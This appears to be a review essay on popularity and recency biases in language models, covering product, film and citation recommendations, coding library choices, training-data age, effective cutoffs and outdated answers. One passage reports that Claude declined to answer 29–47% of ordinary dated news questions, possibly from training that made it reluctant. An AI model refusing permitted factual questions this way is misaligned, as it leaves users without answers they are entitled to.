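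The perfect score with equal specifications is less clearly a bias. The experiment compared known brands with invented ones that had no exposure, rather than very popular brands with less popular ones. A model may also have learned that dermatologists recommend CeraVe, and two products with identical listings are not equally good if one has a better record. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their design cannot separate familiarity with a name from what the model knows about the brand.

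The advantage also depends on the product reaching the model. Chu and Hou built a simple search step that ranked products by how closely their descriptions matched the request, and it put the real brands near the bottom. When it passed only five of the ten products to the model, the real brand was never among them, and its share of recommendations fell from 100% to zero.

### Recommendations based on a person's taste

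The skincare prompts contained nothing about the buyer's past choices. A recommender for films or music usually has a history to work from, and there the comparison with existing systems goes against the expectation that language models are unusually biased. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, gave four models lists of films that people had watched and asked for ten more. They measured popularity bias against each person's own taste:

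bias = average log popularity of recommended films − average log popularity of watched films

A film's popularity here is the number of ratings it had received. The logarithm keeps a few very popular films from dominating the average. A system that recommends blockbusters to someone who watches only blockbusters would score zero. Lichtenberg and colleagues also held back some of each person's films and checked how often a list of ten recommendations included one of them.

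| Recommender | Popularity bias | Lists of ten with a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.46 | 1% |
| Films similar to those watched | 0.96 | 28% |
| Films watched by similar people | 0.63 | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 5% |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 thus leaned less toward popular films than the conventional methods did. Chu and Hou's summary of earlier research mistakenly reports the opposite. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4's score means that its typical recommendation had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the films the person usually watched, compared with 2.6 times for the method based on similar films.

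The language models were also far less accurate, partly because they were given only one person's history, while the conventional systems had learned from everyone's. Conventional systems learn from records of past behavior, such as clicks, which contain more data about popular items, and their own recommendations can add to the imbalance. A language model doesn't have these records, but its training text includes a lot about famous films.

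The prompt could reverse the bias. When Lichtenberg and colleagues asked for niche films and told the models to avoid blockbusters, GPT-4's score fell from 0.39 to −0.97, meaning it recommended films less popular than the person's usual choices. Its hit rate fell to 0.5%. Some of that drop may not reflect worse suggestions, because a good suggestion did not count if the film was missing from the dataset.

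Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, found something similar for films and music. The films that ChatGPT-4 recommended averaged 96 ratings in the data, compared with 100 for the most accurate conventional method and 182 for a list of the most popular films. For music, the averages were 102 for ChatGPT-4 and 153 for the most accurate method. For books, however, ChatGPT-4's choices averaged 40 interactions, compared with 7 for the best conventional method, which matched books by genre and author. But ChatGPT-4 was about twice as accurate as that method on the study's ranking score, so some of its popular choices were good ones.

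In these results, less popular recommendations were not always more varied. Across all users, ChatGPT-4 recommended 553 of the 1,862 films and the most accurate conventional method recommended 744, even though ChatGPT-4's choices were slightly less popular on average. For music, ChatGPT-4 covered more of the catalog than the most accurate conventional method did.

Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and the film data may have been in their training text. Di Palma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 had memorized about 81% of a related film dataset. The comparisons are still good evidence that a language model need not favor popular items more than the system it replaces. But every language model in the film study scored above zero until the prompt asked for niche titles, so the comparisons do not show that language models are neutral.

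### Libraries and programming languages

Programmers often ask for code without saying which tools to use. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight models from 2023 and 2024 chose in such cases. NumPy, which handles numerical data, is one of the most widely used Python libraries (packages of ready-made code). The reference solutions to 305 of the 525 tasks did not use NumPy, but the models used it in responses to 192 of those 305.

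This is evidence of overuse, but a task may count among the 192 even if only a few of its 24 responses (three from each of eight models) used NumPy. The prompt also told the models to use an external library, although other wordings gave similar results. Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries, compared with 34 in the reference solutions, but the models used the favorites more often.

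The models also passed over some fast-growing alternatives. They used the data library pandas in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. When asked to start a web server project, they used Flask in 88% of responses and FastAPI in 9%. The pattern did not hold for distributed computing, which spreads work over many machines. There, the models chose Dask in 52% of responses, Ray in 16% and Celery in 0.4%. Ray and Celery had more stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, where users give stars to projects they like. Celery is also older than Dask, so neither popularity, as measured by stars, nor age explains the choice.

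The choice of programming language is harder to defend. Twist and colleagues asked each model to start five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very fast. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. The models often recommended more suitable languages than they used. When asked to rank languages for the same projects, they put the one they used most first in only 7 of the 40 cases.

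Twist and colleagues doubt that training on an even sample of public code would produce such a strong preference for Python. Python only recently became the leading language on GitHub, so an even sample should contain a more balanced mix of languages. They infer that model developers either chose extra Python for training or rewarded its use later. They had no access to the training text, so they could not measure how much the models amplified Python's share of it.

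Python may also be a practical choice, because a model may write more reliable code in a language that appears more often in its training data. But on a set of tasks whose reference solutions were in Java, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java more often than Python, even though the prompts named no language. Twist and colleagues also mention early evidence that newer coding agents, which work inside existing projects, use a wider range of libraries.

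### Scholarly references

Citations allow a closer comparison with people, because a published paper records which works its authors chose. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to suggest references from memory for machine learning papers published after its training data ended. Its suggestions resembled human reference lists but were more skewed toward highly cited work. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), they also favored prestigious venues and shorter titles.

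In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to write replacements with the same number of references. The works the models chose generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the papers had originally cited for the same purpose. For GPT-5.1, the ratio was about 3.6.

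The models favored famous papers most when they cited a work to support a claim. When they cited a work to disagree with it or compare it with a rival approach, the gap between their choices and people's was much smaller, and two of the six models chose less-cited papers than people did. A general tendency to cite famous papers would not by itself produce this difference.

Some of the gap also comes from the models' limited recall and from people's citation habits. Liu and colleagues compared only the references they could match to a publication record, which were 40–82% of the models' references and 87% of the human ones. The models' rate was lower partly because they invented references or got the details wrong. If models invent references more often when they know only obscure papers on a point, the real references that remain will be disproportionately famous. People cited themselves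 or a direct collaborator in 7–10% of cases, while the models cited those authors in at most 1.6%. Such citations lower the human average when the papers are little known, and those papers aren't necessarily the best ones to cite.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which papers models cite when they don't have to recall them and can't see signs of fame. The researchers showed eleven models random sets of 30 real papers on one topic and let them cite up to ten. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years, and hid the citation counts and journals. None of the 120 papers in the collection was very famous or very obscure.

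The models still concentrated their citations on the same papers. The most cited tenth of papers received 23–30% of all citations, against 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. The collision probability, the chance that two citations go to the same paper, was between 0.0120 and 0.0157, against 0.0091 under random choice. The models also largely agreed with one another, even when they came from different companies.

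Eight experts who did 53 of the same exercises showed no such pattern. On those exercises, the top tenth of papers received 24.5–31.9% of the models' citations and 18.9% of the experts', which is almost exactly the share expected by chance. One expert did 41 of the 53, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. But a strong shared taste should have been easier to detect with only one main judge.

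The models' choices followed the content of the abstracts. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved each title and abstract to a different position and gave it a different invented author, the models still preferred the same papers. Rewording the abstracts made almost no difference. The models tended to choose papers about core methods over papers about applications.

The models may have learned which kinds of ideas researchers tend to cite, in which case popularity still had an indirect effect. But popularity cannot be the whole explanation. In a later part of the experiment, the researchers added each model's own short papers, which no person had ever read or cited, to the collection it chose from. Among these papers, citations were still more concentrated than chance would produce, although the agreement between models did not carry over to them.

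Evidence from actual publications points the other way. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used the wording of abstracts to identify researchers who had started writing with language models. These researchers then cited more books than similar researchers who had not, and the papers they cited were slightly newer and had about 2% fewer citations. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing, people who reached papers through Bing also opened less-cited ones than people who came through Google.

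These results are consistent with the experiments, because an author can have a model polish the prose and still choose the references. Bing's chatbot could also search instead of relying on what it learned in training. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that the models caused the change, and their data end in June 2024. Still, by then, a model's preference for highly cited papers in a test had not led its users to concentrate their citations more on those papers.

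### Popularity as a tie-breaker

Chu and Hou conclude that a brand name works only as a tie-breaker. Their experiments support this for two of the three models. The known brand won when all the listings were equal, lost when a rival had a small advantage, and won again when every rival made the same claim. The film results are compatible with this conclusion, since a person's viewing history gives a model something other than fame to base its choice on.

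A tie between options does not explain the programming results, because the models ranked other languages above Python for the same projects and then wrote Python anyway. It does not explain the reference results well either. The text around a missing citation gives many clues about which paper belongs there, and the models still chose more famous papers.

The difference may be whether the model is given a list to choose from. In the skincare test, the prompt listed all ten products with their ratings and prices, so the model only had to compare them. When a model writes references or code from scratch, it has to come up with the options itself, so it can't consider a little-known paper that it doesn't recall. Smith and colleagues' finding that the papers smaller models recall are more heavily cited fits this explanation. Poor recall cannot explain the Python results, because the models could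 name the alternatives when asked. It seems more likely that they started with the usual language without comparing it with others.

In the skincare study, when Chu and Hou asked the models in Chinese for their top five sunscreen brands, EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of the lists. But when the prompt included EltaMD and nine invented brands with equal specifications, the models recommended EltaMD every time, in both Chinese and English.

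## Age: why training text is older than its stated cutoff

A model answering from memory can use only what was in its training text, and much of that text may be years older than the stated cutoff, which is the latest date the developer says the text covers. For example, a collection with a cutoff of December 2023 could consist mostly of pages from before 2015.

A model's effective cutoff for a source is the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defined the term and proposed a way to measure it. One model can have several effective cutoffs. For example, it may best match the 2019 version of an encyclopedia and the 2022 version of a tax code.

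### Finding the version that a model matches

The method uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It is *e* raised to the power of the average log loss. If a model gives every actual token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.1 it is 10. Suppose a football club's Wikipedia page named one manager in 2019 and another in 2021. A model trained mostly on 2019 copies will give the first name a higher probability, so the 2019 version will have a lower perplexity even if the rest of the page is the same.

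A single page gives a noisy estimate of the effective cutoff, because some edits make a text easier or harder for any model to predict. Cheng and colleagues therefore collected a monthly version of each of the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every page, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values, and averaged the rest. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average. It was the same for larger and smaller models from the same family.

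For some models, the result agreed with what the developers reported. The Pile, an open collection of training text, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, whose weight its makers tripled. Three models trained on the Pile best matched Wikipedia from March 2020. The RedPajama models, an open series, were trained on a March 2023 copy but best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text that Cheng and colleagues found in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023.

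News articles showed no such lag. Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity on New York Times articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020, using models whose web text ended in 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, about when that text ended. News articles usually keep their original wording, while Wikipedia pages exist in many versions, so the lag seems to mainly affect sources that people keep revising.

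A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 may still know about 2022. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the perplexity method to five newer base models with a cutoff of December 2023. The best matches fell between September 2018 and November 2020, 37 to 63 months before that cutoff. They then gave these and eight older models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms were more likely than the past forms was, on average, 0.85 years from the cutoff, compared with an average error of 2.71 years for the perplexity method.

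The smaller OLMo 2 model, for example, matched the October 2018 version of Wikipedia but switched tense at 2023. Its training data evidently included enough recent text for it to learn which verb tense to use with 2023, but not enough to outweigh the older versions of heavily edited pages. Perplexity shows which version of a text a model predicts best, but it is a poor guide to the latest date the model has any information about.

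### Old pages in new crawls

Developers take much of their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each crawl collects what is online at the time, however old it is. If someone copied a Wikipedia article to another site in 2016 and never updated it, a 2023 crawl can still pick up the 2016 text. Cheng and colleagues found many such outdated copies in recent crawls. Developers usually combine several crawls, so one old page can enter the training text more than once.

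Newer crawls do contain newer text. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained small models on Common Crawl text from 2013, 2016 or 2020 and tested them on sentences from 2011 news articles. Models trained on later crawls had higher perplexity on these sentences. If each crawl had contained the same mix of old pages, the crawl year would have made no difference. Part of the effect may come from changes in the kinds of sites Common Crawl collected, which the experiment did not separate from changes in the age of the text.

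Developers also reuse finished datasets. C4 is a cleaned version of a single crawl from April 2019. The developers of LLaMA, RedPajama and OLMo all included it alongside other crawls, some as recent as 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that the effective cutoffs of all three leaned toward C4's date.

### Copies that filters miss

Before training, developers usually run software that removes duplicate text. This software compares wording, so it can miss copies with small differences. C4's developers meant to keep only one instance of any repeated three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues found two documents in the dataset that differed only in spaces and line breaks. Other copies differed only in their citation numbers.

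RefinedWeb, a web dataset for the Falcon models, excludes every page from Wikipedia's own site so that developers can add a clean copy separately, but it still contains copies from other sites. A Falcon model trained only on RefinedWeb had its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from around January 2020, although the dataset's web pages ran to February 2023.

Copies that the duplicate filter misses tend to make the training text older, because older versions have had more time to spread. Suppose a dataset contains the official 2023 copy of a page and four versions from 2017 to 2021 that the filter treats as separate documents. The newest version then makes up a fifth of the text about that subject.

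Removing duplicates can also make a model match older text. One set of Pythia models was trained on the ordinary Pile and another on a version without duplicates. The filter removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia but left older versions from the web, and the version that the models matched best became earlier and less sharply defined. This is the strongest causal evidence in *Dated Data*, because the two training sets differed mainly in their duplicates. It also suggests that a developer who wants a model to match a recent version can repeat that version in the training data.

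### The head start of older facts

Older facts would have an advantage even if every page appeared once and nobody copied anything. Suppose a chief executive runs a company for ten years and a successor takes over one year before the cutoff. If 100 texts a year name the current chief executive, the training text will name the former one 1,000 times and the successor 100 times. A model that reproduced these shares would give the successor's name in one answer out of eleven. At the same rate of coverage, the successor would need ten years in the job to be named as often.

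The ten-to-one ratio depends on equal coverage each year. If coverage instead starts at one unit and grows by a factor *g* every year, the ten earlier years add up to (*g*¹⁰ − 1)/(*g* − 1) units, and the successor's single year has *g*¹⁰.

| Yearly growth in coverage | Mentions of the old fact per mention of the new one | Share of mentions with the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 19% |
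| 50% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

A burst of news can have the same effect as steady growth. If the change of chief executive attracted ten times the usual coverage, the two names would have equally many mentions after one year. A new president might get that much attention, but a shop's new opening hours almost certainly would not. The head start is therefore probably largest for facts whose changes get little coverage.

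People also keep writing about a year long after it ends, so much of the text about recent events does not exist yet at the cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In [year]" in OLMo 2's first-stage pretraining text. The most frequent year was 2008, although the model's cutoff is in 2023. This count measures which years the texts mention, not when people wrote them, since an article from 2020 may discuss 2008.

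The pattern also depends on the kind of sentence, so recent years are not rare in every context. When van Adrichem and colleagues tested sentences such as "The party was fun in [year]", the probabilities of the years rose toward the cutoff and then dropped sharply.

The simple count also ignores dates within the text. A sentence naming who ran the company in 2015 does not contradict one naming someone else for 2023, and a model can learn both. The head start matters most when neither the text nor the question gives a date. *ViAdminShift* (2026) examines a real case, Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, and reports that most of the models tested still used the old map by default. It suggests that older text about the map may be the reason, but the researchers did not measure the training data, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

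### Choices that change the age of the mix

Developers can offset some of this lag late in pretraining. OLMo 2 was trained first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that, between the two stages, the year at which the model switched tense moved from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one. They also counted which verb forms followed "In [year] there" in the training text, and found that the switch came at 2020 in the first collection and 2024 in the second.

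Text that a model sees late in pretraining can thus shift it toward the present, even when there is much less of it than of the earlier text. The second collection was still not mainly about recent years, since the year it mentioned most often was 2010. Its makers chose the text for quality, so its newer verb pattern may have been a side effect. Here, selecting for quality did not make the mix older, but a filter that favored long-established reference works or classic books might.

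Copyright can make the training mix older. Old books that are out of copyright are easy to include, and they shift the mix if a developer uses many of them or repeats them often. Restrictions on newer material can have the same effect. According to Cheng and colleagues, Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from its recent crawls because of copyright concerns and stopped collecting them.

Datasets already built from earlier crawls can still contain those articles. A developer that combines old and new crawls may have many of the newspaper's older articles but few of its recent ones, unless it gets those another way. If many publishers withdrew, the news in training text could become dated while the rest of the web text stayed current. One newspaper's removal doesn't show how large this effect is.

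### Cutoffs measured with dated questions

The perplexity method needs a model's token probabilities, which many companies do not release. Researchers can instead ask a model about events with known dates and look for the point where its answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, on events chosen because they were hard to predict, such as the killing of an insurance executive outside a New York hotel. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and a statistical method then looked for dates when the average score changed.

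Some models' scores dropped at more than one date. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Scores for Google's Gemma 3 27B also dropped twice, at February 2023 and May 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may come from different phases of training, such as a first round of pretraining that ended in early 2023 and later additions with less text.

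There are two reasons for caution about the earlier drop. First, Claude declined to answer 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second. If a refusal scores zero, the questions it did answer averaged about 1.75 in both periods, so the score fell in 2023 because Claude answered fewer questions, not because its answers got worse. It may have had less information about that year's events, or its later training may have made it more reluctant to answer questions about them.

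The other is that the same date appears in many unrelated models. Pęzik and colleagues list measured cutoffs for 35 models, and 18 of them, from ten developers, have a drop in January or February 2023. Ten developers are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same two months by chance. They may have used some of the same web datasets, or the questions may have become slightly harder at that point. xAI's Grok-4 had no drop until late 2024, so the later questions were answerable, but they could still have been harder for weaker models.

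Asking a model for its cutoff is less reliable than testing it. When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024, and the model's test scores dropped on material from September 2023. September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, a much older model that people have been writing about for years, so GPT-OSS-120B may have repeated a date that was common in its training text.

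### Recent models and their release dates

Newer measurements show that a stated cutoff can also be too early. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts high, declines and then stays low. The third column gives the first month at the low level.

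| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches its low level | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |

To check whether the later questions were harder, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older models that could not have known the answers. Between the first and last four months of the test period, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points, while the older models' accuracy fell by about 4. The exact dates are less certain, because the date for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from March to June 2026 when the researchers repeated the analysis on random samples of the questions. The four-month difference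 from its stated cutoff could therefore be much smaller.

Li and colleagues looked for the most recent events that models had any information about. *Dated Data* tested which version of pages that had existed for years the models predicted best, so its much longer lags don't contradict these results. A model could contain information about an interest rate decision from May 2026 and still predict a 2019 description of the central bank better than a newer one.

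Some of a model's knowledge can also end well before its stated cutoff. On its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page, Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge in some domains may end in January 2025. Anthropic stated that Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ran to July 2025 but that its knowledge was reliable only to February 2025. In the financial test, Haiku's accuracy fell from 37% for January 2025 to 27% for February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model thus seems to have gained little usable knowledge of these facts from the last five months of text in its training data. This is likely because the text rarely mentioned them, since models learn a fact poorly when it appears only a few times in training.

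Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) observed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that stated cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. In the dates that Pęzik and colleagues list, the gap is ten months for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and twelve months for Llama 3.3 from December 2024. For the four 2026 models in the table above, it is four to six months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, a gap of about three months.

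A model's knowledge keeps aging after its release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9. When version 5.1 replaced it as the latest Fable model in September, Fable 5's newest training text was about seven months old.

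## Staleness: when models give an old answer after seeing a newer one

Suppose someone asks a model who coaches a football club, and it names a coach who has left. If the club changed coaches after the model's training cutoff, the new coach's name was not in the training text. If the change came two years before the cutoff, the training text probably included both names, so the model gave the old answer despite having seen the newer one. A model can also give an old answer that is still valid, such as a statistical method from the 1970s that still works just as well.

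When a model gives an old answer despite having a newer one in its training text, or chooses an older method, that is evidence that models return to older material. An old answer is not evidence of this if the training text lacked the newer one, because even a model that always gave the newest answer in its training text would make that error. This explanation is often hard to rule out, because the training text may not cover a particular change even if it happened before the model's stated cutoff.

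### Former office-holders and invented ones

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, sorted wrong answers in a similar way. They asked each of six open models (2 to 9 billion parameters) 3,511 questions about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned something in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They then compared each answer with Wikidata's dated list of who had held that role.

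Wrong answers about facts that had changed since a model's cutoff fell into three groups. Some were correct at the cutoff, and the model was only missing later news. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 gave Tom Wolf, who was governor at its cutoff. Others were already out of date at the cutoff. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 gave Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff, so at least one newer name already existed. In the third group, the answer did not match any past or present holder on record. Asked about the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, Llama 2 gave a name that does not appear on the list of the club's coaches.

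| Model | Cutoff | Holder who left before the cutoff | Holder at the cutoff | Nobody on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 190 | 165 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 58 | 46 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 76 | 81 | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 18 | 19 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 71 | 56 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 41 | 29 | 187 |

Invented answers were the most common of these errors in all six models. They outnumbered answers from before the cutoff by about two to one in the larger Gemma model and thirteen to one in Qwen.

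When the models named a real former holder, that person had already left by the cutoff in 454 of 850 cases, or slightly more than half. Compared with picking at random from everyone who had held the post, the models leaned toward the latest name in their training text. A club has only one coach at the cutoff but may have had ten before, and a random pick from those eleven names would be an earlier coach ten times out of eleven.

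The remaining questions had correct answers that dated from before the cutoff. The models gave 2,615 correct answers and 1,903 that named a holder from the wrong period. Llama 2, for example, said that Toshiba owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp. But some of the 1,903 answers are too new, such as a coach from 2018 for a question about 2014, so the count does not measure a pull toward the past.

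A model's apparent confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is out of date. Elbadry and colleagues measured how spread out the models' probabilities were as they answered. The average spread was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for answers from before the cutoff and 2.93 for invented ones. A filter based on this measure missed 55% of the answers from before the cutoff.

The researchers had more success with a simple classifier they trained on the models' internal states. Given one fact that had changed since the cutoff and one that had not, it scored the changed fact higher 83–95% of the time, compared with 49–57% for existing methods. They also asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff at least 97.5% of the time.

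Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the classifier detects what each model has learned, rather than features of the question. However, they trained a separate classifier for each model, and each classifier may have partly learned which years are late relative to that model's training data.

### Moving a model to a later year

An earlier experiment shows more directly that a model can store a newer answer and still give an older one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions that did not mention a date, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The researchers measured how closely the wording of each model answer overlapped with the correct answer for every year. Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019.

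The largest Llama 2 model scored 17.2 against the correct answers for 2022. When Zhao and colleagues added the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples, the score rose to 27.4. They also trained the model further on 5,000 questions and their correct 2022 answers, without mentioning a date. This raised the score from 17.2 to 27.9, an improvement of 62%.

The extra training could not have taught the model the test answers, because the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages. Training on answers from random years also did not make the model's answers more recent. The model must therefore have already stored many of the newer answers. The prompt alone produced nearly all of the gain, which suggests that much of the problem was that the questions did not specify a year.

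However, the model had probably stored some newer answers only weakly or not at all. When Zhao and colleagues trained it to answer as of other years, it did best with 2019, and better with 2010 and 2015 than with 2022. They suggest that the training text contained too little about the most recent facts, which would fit with older facts having had more time to be written about.

### Functions that libraries have replaced

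Staleness is easier to check in code, because libraries have numbered versions and a program either runs or fails. When maintainers deprecate a library function, they advise programmers to use a replacement, but the old function usually keeps working for a while before they remove it.

In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 28,125 pieces of public Python code, of which 9,022 used a deprecated function and 19,103 used its replacement. They cut each piece off just before that function and had seven models write the next line. Most completions used neither function. Among those that used one or the other, 25–38% used the deprecated one.

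The models appeared to use deprecated functions in proportion to their 32% share of the sample, partly because of how the test was designed. The models mostly followed the surrounding code, choosing the deprecated function 70–90% of the time in code that had originally used it and only 9–18% of the time in code that had used the replacement.

Four of the seven models switched from old functions to new ones more often than the reverse. A general pull toward older material would produce the opposite pattern. CodeLlama, for example, switched to the new function in 13.1% of the older code and to the old function in 12.1% of the newer code. The new functions were about twice as common in the sample, so frequency may have offset some effect of age.

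The results also depended on how a library had changed. The models used deprecated functions in roughly 50–70% of cases for PyTorch, a machine learning library, but in less than about 20% for NumPy. PyTorch's maintainers had moved many functions to a new location without changing how they work, so the surrounding code gave few clues about whether to use the old location or the new one.

Newer models still do worse on recent changes. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, from memory and without tools or reasoning. Scores were about equal across versions for functions that had stayed the same, but fell toward the newest versions for functions that had changed. How close a version was to a model's training cutoff did not explain the drop. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and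 86.1 on changed ones. When three of the models could reason first, their scores rose, but the gap between unchanged and changed functions still widened at the same rate across versions.

Telling the models which version to use made no measurable difference, but in *Set the Clock*, naming the year helped a lot. Training data may contain many sentences that link an office-holder to a year, but much less text that links a function's exact form to a version number.

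The models usually chose the wrong function from the right version or made one up. They seldom used a function from another version. They mixed versions more often in arguments, the settings that a function accepts. When GPT-5.5 had to list arguments from memory, 4–6% came from another version. Cipollone and colleagues think that models fall back on common functions that exist in most versions, which would be an effect of frequency more than age. Such code often runs without errors, so running it does not reveal every outdated usage.

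### Older choices that still work

An old library version can still be a valid choice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and asked them to state the version of each library they used. The versions lagged each model's cutoff by 9 to 31 months and clustered on a few popular releases. Across all ten models, 43% of the NumPy versions stated were 1.24.3.

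These choices could cause security and compatibility problems. When the models wrote the version in a comment next to the code, 37–56% of tasks included at least one version with a known security flaw. In 72–91% of cases, the flaw was public before the model's cutoff. Only 20–63% of the programs passed a check that installed the chosen versions and looked for incompatible code. Most of the failures happened during installation. Asking the models to choose safe versions did not help much, but giving them version numbers from an outside source did.

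The lag may have causes other than age. About three quarters of the questions dated from 2020 to 2022, before the newer versions existed. Many real projects also stay on old versions for years, so those version numbers are common in public code. The models also did not always specify a version when they could leave it out. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries when it had to write one in a comment, but for only 6% when it wrote a separate list of required libraries. If the list gives no version, the installer normally fetches a recent one.

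A preference for highly cited papers might lead models to suggest older papers than people do, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who write with language models cite slightly newer work, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, because the researchers may have chosen their references without a model's help.

### Rankings that favor newer dates

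There is also evidence that models favor newer text. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, rank 100 passages by relevance to a search query. They then added made-up publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, each a year later than the one above, and had the models rank the passages again. In every model's new ranking, the average date of the top ten passages was later, by 0.8 to 4.8 years. The largest move by a single passage was 95 places.

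The average effect was small, since a model that sorted only by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer. Some of the shift may also be unrelated to dates, because the best passages always had the oldest dates and any random reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. For the same reason, the test could hardly detect a preference for older passages.

Fang and colleagues also tested four of the models on pairs of equally relevant passages. They dated the passage a model had preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025, and the model changed its choice in up to 25% of cases. Again, they always gave the newer date to the passage the model had rejected, so any change of choice, whatever the reason, would count as a preference for the newer date. The two tests suggest that models favor newer dates, but the evidence is not strong.

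### Why search does not settle the matter

A model that can search the web or read files is not limited to its training text, so search can in principle fix both missing news and stale recall. But the model may not look for the information, the search may return something outdated, or the model may use current information incorrectly.

Coding agents do not always read the material they are given. In one test, *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) gave eight models access to a library's files and prompted them to use it. In 24% of trials, the agent never opened the library. One model, Luna, searched the files for function names it already expected, so it missed features it did not recall. At a higher effort setting, Luna read 15 library files instead of 2, and the pass rate rose from 51.4% to 84.5%.

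A search can also return an old fact because the old and new versions look alike. *StaleBench* (2026) examines this problem in agents that store facts as they learn them. Such an agent might have one note that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both notes match a question about his current team about equally well. In tests on real facts, similarity search returned the outdated fact 53% of the time. This is close to chance, so the search does not really favor old facts.

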